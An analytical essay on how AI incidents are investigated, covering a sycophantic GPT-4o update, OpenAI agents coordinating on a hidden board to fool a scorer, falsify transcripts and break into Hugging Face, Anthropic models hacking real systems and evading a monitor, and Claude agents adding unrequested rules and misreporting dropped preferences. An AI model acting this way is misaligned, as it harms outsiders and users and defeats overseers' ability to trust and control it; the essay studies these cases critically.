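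Before the release, OpenAI had offered the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This fits the explanation, since we should expect it if users reward flattery. But we should also expect it if the update had improved the model in other ways, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1.

OpenAI says it usually tests adjustments separately before combining them. Those tests might have served as a partial ablation, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage of its review. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial, but any of them could still have affected sycophancy by itself. If OpenAI had kept the separate models, it could have measured how sycophantic each one was.

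A full test would try all eight combinations of the three changes, from none to all three. If sycophancy appeared only when all three were present, removing any one would make it disappear. But if any two were enough, removing one would make no difference, and someone who tried only single removals might conclude that none of the changes mattered. Training is also partly random, so OpenAI would need to train several models for each combination to be sure that a difference was not due to chance.

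Willison had called the first explanation "relatively thin", but he praised the second and compared it to a good report on a computer outage. The second explains how OpenAI trains and reviews its models, and it admits that the company released the update although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. That is useful for preventing similar mistakes. OpenAI also offers a plausible mechanism for the sycophancy, but little evidence that it operated in this case. OpenAI could have looked for that evidence by training a version without the thumbs-up signal. If that version had been just as sycophantic, OpenAI would have had to look for another cause.

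## The Hugging Face intrusion: testing an account of what AI agents were after

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then shut down and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, so investigators had to work out from the records what the agents were after.

OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent is told of a weakness in a program and has to use it to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. An automated scorer then marks the attempt. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found an unapproved message board where they could write to one another, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

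### Did the agents want solutions?

Early reports said the agents were looking for answers to the test. According to Fortune (2026), they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* likewise says that they broke in to steal solutions.

In late August, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

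Both accounts explain the break-in equally well, so only other records can decide between them.

| What the records contain | If the agents mainly wanted solutions | If they mainly wanted to learn about the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents already believed their exercises were impossible | Surprising, because an impossible exercise has no solution to steal | Expected, because they could pass only by fooling the scorer |
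| The agents could derive any flag before the attack | Surprising, unless they wanted worked solutions and not just flags | Expected, because they thought the scorer would reject a derived flag |
| Interest in Hugging Face fell when nothing about the scorer turned up | Interest should have depended on whether they found solutions | Expected |

Perhaps 30–40% of the exercises really are impossible, because the named weakness gives no way to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible exercise. A count of how many of the 700 attackers had one would make this argument much stronger.

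The agents worked out how to derive the flags within hours of setting up the board, about two days before the main attack. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit the flags. OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting the derived flag.

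This is strong evidence that the agents did not attack Hugging Face to get flags. It is weaker evidence that they did not want worked solutions, meaning the steps someone had used to exploit the named weakness, because an agent with a solvable exercise could have copied those steps and satisfied even the strict scorer it imagined.

The fall in interest is the weakest evidence of the three. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity would then have fallen whatever the agents were after, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The investigators could learn more from the agents that kept running, by checking whether each one gave up after failing to find solutions or after failing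 to find the scorer.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. Agreeing on questions limits what investigators can look into, but it doesn't commit them to saying in advance what would count against an answer, as preregistering a hypothesis does.

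They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them long enough to fill a shelf of books.

On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. These could show how the attack worked, but they were a poor guide to why agents joined it. An agent that read about the attack and carried on with something else might never appear in such a set, so nearly every agent in it would be an attacker.

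For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had searched the ExploitGym runs for any that mentioned the board, whatever the agent did next, so the investigators could now measure what share of agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack, over 90% joined in. The investigators could also see that, before joining, the agents had mostly been working on ways to fool the scorer.

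Even this set leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, which never reached the board. Testing whether impossible exercises drove agents to cheat would require comparing how common such exercises were among agents that found the board and those that didn't.

### Tracing 100 messages

To check OpenAI's claim that the larger set was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for each message's author.

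On the second visit, this check had shown how incomplete the set of about 285 transcripts was. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

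With the larger set, the search found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases. In another six it found the agent but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. It could not identify the author of the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is slightly too confident, because if the true share were 97%, a sample of 100 would still contain at most one message from outside the set about a fifth of the time. But the check is excellent, because it could have shown that the set was incomplete, as it did on the first run.

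It could not reveal messages that agents sent by other routes or deleted from the board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of what the agents sent one another through the same system, and the investigators' own searches suggest that the agents used other channels much less.

The new transcripts changed the report considerably. The investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had thought it referred to a stage of some project. They also found that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

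### Ninety-seven agents out of a hundred

To find out why agents joined, the investigators studied the 100 that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They had AI agents label every motive they could find in each transcript. Ninety-seven of the 100 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or in the records of other agents' runs, so at least 86 showed both.

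So the claim that the scorer mattered more depends on a second set of labels, which gave each agent one primary motive. That motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The two groups would be equal if 15 agents labeled as seeking the scorer belonged in the other group. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to check the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want to read another agent's run to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had judged it, so some of the 30% may belong with the 60%.

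Some of the agents that mattered most are also hard to classify. The search for a way into Hugging Face began when the agent that had founded the board wanted a restricted dataset of another AI model's attempts at a similar test. The agent that later made the most important advance in the attack hoped to find earlier attempts at its own exercise, which it thought might contain new ideas even if they had all failed. Both agents seem to have been at least as interested in solutions as in the scorer.

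The question of what the agents were after therefore covers hundreds of singular causal claims, and the answer may differ from one agent to another. The evidence shows fairly well that the first reports left out an important motive, but it gives weaker support to the claim that this motive was the main one. According to Fortune, OpenAI had said that its models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", but that fits both accounts, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

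### Can an agent's written reasoning reveal its motive?

Most of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote while working out what to do next. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators use this written reasoning, but warn that it does not always match the reasoning that produces a model's actions.

There are good reasons to take the agents' written reasoning seriously here. They wrote it during the attack, before they knew how it would end. They expected the scorer to read their actions, but they openly planned in their reasoning to deceive it, apparently assuming that it would not look there. Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of these agents then reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too, which an agent trying to make itself look good would be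 unlikely to write.

The agents' behaviour also fits what they wrote. Some ended their own runs early, giving up their chance of passing, so that the others could learn about the scorer. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, which would be pointless unless they believed the scorer would read them. This is good evidence that they wanted to fool the scorer, though it doesn't show that they attacked Hugging Face for that reason.

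But the reasons the 100 agents gave were not independent evidence, because the agents had all been reading the same board, where fooling the scorer was the main topic. An agent that joined simply because everyone else was joining would probably have repeated the reason on the board when it wrote down its own. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped vaguely to find something interesting. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents' training had included working with other agents, which might explain why they followed requests on the board so readily.

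Changing the situation, as in the shutdown tests on Gemini, would test motive better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use only a certain tool. When the tool was broken, the model disobeyed in a way that looked like deliberate deception. It stopped disobeying once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

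The results of such experiments can also have more than one explanation. In another example from the same post, the model Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by building a test's answers into its work, but stopped when it had to state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the cheating to poor judgement, but a model that cheated knowingly might also have stopped, because having to report on itself may have signalled that someone was checking.

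For Hugging Face, researchers could rebuild the board in a sealed copy of the test and give some agents the scorer's code and others worked solutions. If the agents were mainly after the scorer, the first group should target an imitation Hugging Face less than the second. Nobody can try this on the research model that supplied about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI says even its own researchers no longer have access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied the other 5%, is still available, but its agents may have been after something else.

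### Records that the agents had altered

The agents, unlike a car's electronics, had a motive to falsify their own records, and some of them learned how. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool results that an agent faked.

The investigators found only small, obvious fakes that tested the technique. Better fakes would have been harder to find, so finding none doesn't show that there were none. Wijk and colleagues reason that if agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable forgery, some transcripts should contain attempts of middling quality, and they found none. This is a sensible hoop test, but it relies on the search being able to find such attempts, and the search missed some fakes that they already knew about.

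The damage to the records makes the sequence of events harder to establish than the motive. The agents faked the results of actions, but a search found no agents planning to alter their written reasoning. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, though the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, the last day examined. The message board is less certain to be complete, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had broken into more of OpenAI's systems and might have been able to delete messages.

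### Using a participant to analyse the evidence

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

They list several errors they caught late. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

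Wijk and colleagues add that they cannot rule out that the model lied to them. Its sympathy with the agents is a more likely source of error in the motive labels. An analyst that accepts each agent's view of itself will record only the motives the agent states. People could label 20 of the 100 transcripts by hand, and another company's model could label all 100. If the 60% and 30% stayed about the same, the investigators could worry less that the results depended on who did the labelling.

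### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact anything in their report that was not already public. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase much of the rest. Critics have objected that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation can edit the findings.

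Wijk and colleagues are open about most of this. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them the data that exposed the gaps in their earlier drafts, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted good publicity.

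The critics' complaint is stronger against some conclusions than others. OpenAI had little to gain from finding that its agents wanted to fool a scorer rather than steal solutions, since both motives look bad. But it had a lot at stake in the questions it left out, such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

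The investigators can say why agents joined this attack, but their evidence also starts too late to show why OpenAI's agents had begun making secret message boards. The period they studied began on 26 June, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack.

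### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its findings in a 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood's report was 91 pages long. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that one internal research model mainly drove the incident. It also says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their tasks.

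The two investigations agree about the models, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. The outside investigators relied on OpenAI for their data, and OpenAI drew on their work. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

OpenAI's report is more useful on why nobody stopped the agents sooner, a question that the outsiders could not ask. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI called the incident a failure of security and equally of alignment, meaning that the models' aims differed from what the company intended.

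OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim is about something that did not happen, but it is unusually easy to test. Anyone with the transcripts can run those safeguards on them and count the alarms. They would need to use the July version, not one that OpenAI improved after studying the attack. It would be harder to show that the alarms would have stopped the agents, because the agents might have responded by trying something else.

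### What a full investigation would need

On 28 July, the day before METR agreed its seven questions with OpenAI, it published its view of what such an investigation requires. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also do ablations on that data. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

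By that standard, Wijk and colleagues had about half of what they needed. They had nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not run the main model or search its training data. They would need most of what they lacked to learn why the model was disposed to behave as it did.

Ezell and colleagues ask which records companies should keep so that anyone can investigate at all. They recommend three kinds:

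- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including its written reasoning, with the time of each entry.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the model, its settings, a history of changes to it, and a way for investigators to run it again.
- **Information about tools:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, what state the tool was in, and what errors occurred.

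The transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion did not record when each action took place, so the investigators had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. In a check against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the order of a cause and its supposed effect.

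Some records disappeared for understandable reasons. On 6 July, while fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system that held the agents' first message board, which erased the board's messages. It later locked away the main model, which may have been prudent, but Ezell and colleagues recommend allowing access instead. A company could meet both aims by keeping a sealed copy that investigators can run under supervision.

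Ezell and colleagues worried mainly that companies might delete logs too soon or refuse to share them. At Hugging Face, the agents also put the logs at risk. METR argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as any other system essential to their security.

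## Anthropic's four incidents: looking for other cases that the explanation should cover

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own hacking tests for similar incidents and found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains the break-ins mainly by the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. In each test, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to find a hidden "flag" on another machine. But the tests, built by an outside company, were misconfigured and gave the models internet access. The models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness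 and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test).

Anthropic proposed this explanation after reading the transcripts, so it is unsurprising that the explanation fitted them. But the explanation has other consequences, which Anthropic had not used in constructing it. If a model attacked because it thought nothing was real, good evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Similar attacks should also be rare when models know they are on the real internet. Investigators can check the first consequence with re-runs and the second by searching for other cases. Anthropic tried both, then published a much longer assessment on 9 September and withdrew part of its July explanation. By then it had also found a fourth incident.

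### What each model took its target to be

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside company's systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name and stopped |
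| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise, but never simulated |

Belief in a simulation could therefore explain only the first two incidents. Anthropic already knew in July that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real. To explain this case, it attributed a broader mistaken belief to the models, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. That belief would fit almost any attack by a model on something it can reach, so it explains little unless someone can show that changing the belief changes what the model does.

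To test what Opus 4.7's conduct depended on, Anthropic restarted the run near the attack, and the model acted against the real company in 69% of re-runs. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). Adding a banner that said access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading of public pages. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model's conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission. But it had hardly considered the question, which Anthropic calls recklessness. Its reasoning mentioned permission in only 1.5% of re-runs, and when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

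The internal research model's case fits the July explanation better. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model looked for the target elsewhere, tested at length whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this part of the incident with only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model never attacked, although it always looked for simulated targets instead.

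In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that this model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But in re-runs from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript had recorded an unusually good outcome. If the chance of stopping was the same and independent for every ten actions, the model had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

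Another re-run suggests a different cause, the lack of a way to quit. Anthropic gave the model a command for abandoning the task without penalty, and it then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had such a command, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working. That model accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, failed, tried seven more times, and eventually attacked an outsider. Anthropic has not re-run this incident. It has only read the transcript and asked the model questions at various points in it. An obvious test would be to restart the run with a working command.

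### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5, which spent much of its run trying to get an email address, a phone number and money so that it could register with PyPI. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies took 79% of the results as signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. Some of this gap arises because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, but nobody had asked the original. Even without being asked, though, the original had described 72% of the results as simulated.

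Anthropic then restarted the run at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, and planted signs that the internet was real, such as details of security certificates. In 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, the model said that its target might be real. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. Only a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

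The mistaken belief seems to have been a cause of the upload, because the model stopped once it could no longer doubt that the target was real. But the July explanation is incomplete. The upload also depended on the model's readiness to go ahead while in doubt, since a model that cared enough about avoiding harm to outsiders would have stopped when it thought the target might be real.

The belief may have come partly from the model's drive to finish the task. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it committed to the upload, up to 88% of its answers said they might. By the time it published the package, hardly any did. The model was also twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Tools for reading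 the model's internal states gave weak hints of doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the Opus 4.6 incident in the missing set. That incident happened in January, but in July Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

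Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

How much this null result shows depends on how likely the search was to find another incident if there was one. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works well. A search that finds half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, whereas one that finds 80% would do so 41% of the time.

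Suppose the search finds 80% of incidents. If the transcripts contain one more incident, the chance of missing it is 0.2, so finding nothing favours "no more" over "one more" by 5 to 1. If the search misses each incident independently, finding nothing favours "no more" over "three more" by 125 to 1. A large number of similar incidents is therefore very unlikely, but one or two could easily remain.

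However, the misses may not be independent. If the first stage cannot recognise a certain kind of internet access, it will discard every incident of that kind. The second stage has a different weakness, because a Claude model may wrongly accept another Claude model's justifications. Anthropic found this problem in one of its monitors, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

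The wider search found the Mythos 5 incident, but Anthropic already knew about that incident and could have designed the search with it in mind. A better check would be to have someone else plant invented incidents of various kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

Even a perfect search for attacks would be a poor test of the July explanation. To find out whether mistaking the internet for a simulation leads to attacks, Anthropic would also need to look at runs where models reached the internet and did no harm, as the Flight 38 investigators looked at flights that landed normally. Suppose models had made this mistake in 500 runs and attacked in two. The mistake would rarely be enough to cause an attack, and Anthropic would have to explain what was different about those two runs. Anthropic does not give such a count, but it has the transcripts to attempt one.

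The null result counts against the idea that Claude attacks outsiders whenever it gets online. It is much weaker evidence about what Claude does when it has an open connection and a hacking task it cannot solve, because few of the 481 million transcripts are likely to combine the two.

METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised to give details later, and without them it is hard to know how much weight to give this result.

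### When the internet was meant to be there

The most useful comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in this case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the model did not break out of its test environment and that the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

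The institute's report appeared five days after Anthropic's July explanation, so Anthropic probably did not base the explanation on this case. If Mythos 5 misbehaved only because a faulty test had misled it about internet access, it should have behaved well in the institute's case. It did not, which counts against Anthropic's explanation.

How strongly the Mythos 5 case counts as a counterexample depends on what the model believed. It might have thought that this internet was fake too, since it had reached that conclusion before despite good evidence against it. Anthropic said in September that it still planned to assess these transcripts. The unauthorised actions may also have been much milder than publishing malware. If so, they could have had a different cause. Opus 4.7 is a clearer counterexample to a general claim that Claude attacks only what it thinks is simulated, because it plainly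 described its target as real in its reasoning.

Anthropic also built artificial versions of the incidents. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model said something was fake. Mythos 5 usually said the whole environment was fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and decided the people were bots.

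No model did severe harm while saying that everything was real, which fits the July explanation. But a model looking for an excuse to continue would say the same things, and in this exercise the models were right that the environment was fake. The two newer models also did less harm than Mythos 5 even in runs where they concluded that the environment was fake, so that belief cannot explain the whole difference.

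Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes later tests, called Siren, that show a similar pattern. The newest Claude models suspected a test more often than Mythos 5 did, but they misused outside resources in at most 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

### The faulty test or the model?

In its July statement, Anthropic weighed a fault in the test against a fault in the model. One way to separate them is to keep the situation the same and change the model. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 incident just before the model committed to its plan, and had Mythos 5 and other models take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of the re-runs, while Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in all of them. The same faulty test could therefore lead to very different conduct, depending on the model.

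The models ranked differently in the internal research model's incident, where Opus 5 hardly ever held back and the finished version of Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. These re-runs cover only one turn and make each model continue from another model's actions, so they are a rough guide to what that model would have done from the start. But they still show that the misconfiguration does not explain the conduct by itself.

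But Mythos 5 could not have reached PyPI without the misconfiguration. The upload needed both the open connection and a model that would use it this way, so both count as root causes, whichever Anthropic fixes first. The water and the heat exchanger on Flight 38 were both root causes in the same way.

Anthropic also looked for what in training had caused Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and found no single root cause. Milder versions of the behaviour occurred in training but did not become more common as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded them.

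Anthropic's best lead comes from exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a blocked task. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises of this kind and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. It later resumed training from a midpoint with a larger set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 in simulated scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

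This is the kind of retraining experiment OpenAI did not report for its sycophantic GPT-4o. It supports the general claim that these exercises reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic goes further and says leaving them out probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. To connect this with the incident, Anthropic could restart it with the retrained model and see whether the model still uploads the package.

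### METR's investigation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company whose models carried out the attacks. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic has also given METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

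METR does not seem to have published its findings on the incidents yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the report as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give in that report. Redactions could be a bigger problem in a report on the incidents if they removed evidence readers need to judge a disputed cause.

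## Claims that Claude sabotaged code: searching a record for a suspected cause

In the last week of November 2026, several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work, and Anthropic denied it. Some of the developers had suspected sabotage first and then searched their code for evidence.

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the developer Pietro Schirano, who wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. On 27 November Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, said he had asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to audit Keeper's code, and that it found Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates IQ. Edwin Arbus replied for Anthropic that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work."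 He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

### What Keeper's logs may show

Kozloski later published a timeline that one of his engineers had drawn from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the history of the code, and that Neon had summarised. The website Freedom Bunker gives the fullest account of it. According to Kozloski:

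- On 20 October, Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, one of its helper agents had shelved ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another had added skin tone.
- On 22 October, Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later its review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them.
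- On 19 November, Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that all the preferences were included. In a note 11 minutes later, it recorded that one in seven members in a sample had none left that Keeper could use.

If this is accurate, Claude did not follow an instruction and gave people false information about what it had done. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. But "sabotage" also implies that Claude meant to damage the work, and the timeline doesn't establish that.

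The word "silently" is also disputed. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that "the fix drops those preferences". A line in the summary sent with the code also mentioned this. Kozloski replied that only an automated bot had read all the code, and that nobody had requested the rule. Both may be right. Claude's disclosure was easy to miss, but a saboteur would have had good reason to leave it out, so the disclosure is some evidence against a deliberate plan.

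Kozloski also says Claude lied when it reported that every preference was in. Whether it lied depends on what the agent drafting the message knew. Claude was working through several agents, and one may not have seen what another had done a month earlier. The note about the missing preferences came after the draft. The full transcript should show whether the drafting agent had read about the deletion beforehand. If it had, a lie becomes much more likely. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that Kozloski offered to show independent researchers his evidence over a live screen-share, but had not released the logs behind his claim about the IQ model.

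### Error, caution or a safety feature

The suspicion had some basis. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code in test scenarios. Anthropic had also already limited its own product in secret, releasing Claude Fable 5 in June with hidden safeguards that made the model less effective at some work on developing large language models. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) found that even AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected. Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguards visible. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said it had hidden them because users can probe visible safeguards, so those take longer to build.

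Those safeguards are a poor explanation of what happened at Keeper. They targeted people building language models, and Anthropic says it withdrew them in June. The code that dropped the preferences dates from October, belongs to a dating service and lists a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, as co-author.

Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, quotes Anthropic's announcement of a newer restriction, which limited some of Fable 5.2's skills during training, including improving the architecture of language models. This could disappoint someone doing that kind of research, but it wouldn't make Claude delete a dating preference. Breunig also cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a rival model. The announced restriction and secret sabotage would both lower the score, so the score doesn't help us tell which explanation is right.

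Overcaution fits the Keeper timeline better. One agent called a trait "protected", others treated the label as a rule, and on 20 November an agent working on a new task adopted it. But Arbus proposed this explanation after reading the complaints, and it could fit almost any restriction that a user did not want. It has some independent support, because the same code also discarded preferences that mentioned freckles, which Keeper's model did not track. An agent that objected only to choosing partners by skin colour had no reason to discard those preferences, but a clumsy or overcautious one might have. This is weaker evidence against the idea that Claude wanted to damage the product in any way it could.

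Breunig suggests a more ordinary cause, which is that AI companies now train models to make decisions without checking in, and users who dislike a decision may see it as sabotage. In his experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change many variables on the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, which Anthropic did not make. If those models drop users' preferences as often as Claude does, there is no need to look for a motive specific to Anthropic.

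A model can also give up. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A researcher waiting for results might well call that sabotage, though it has little to do with Keeper.

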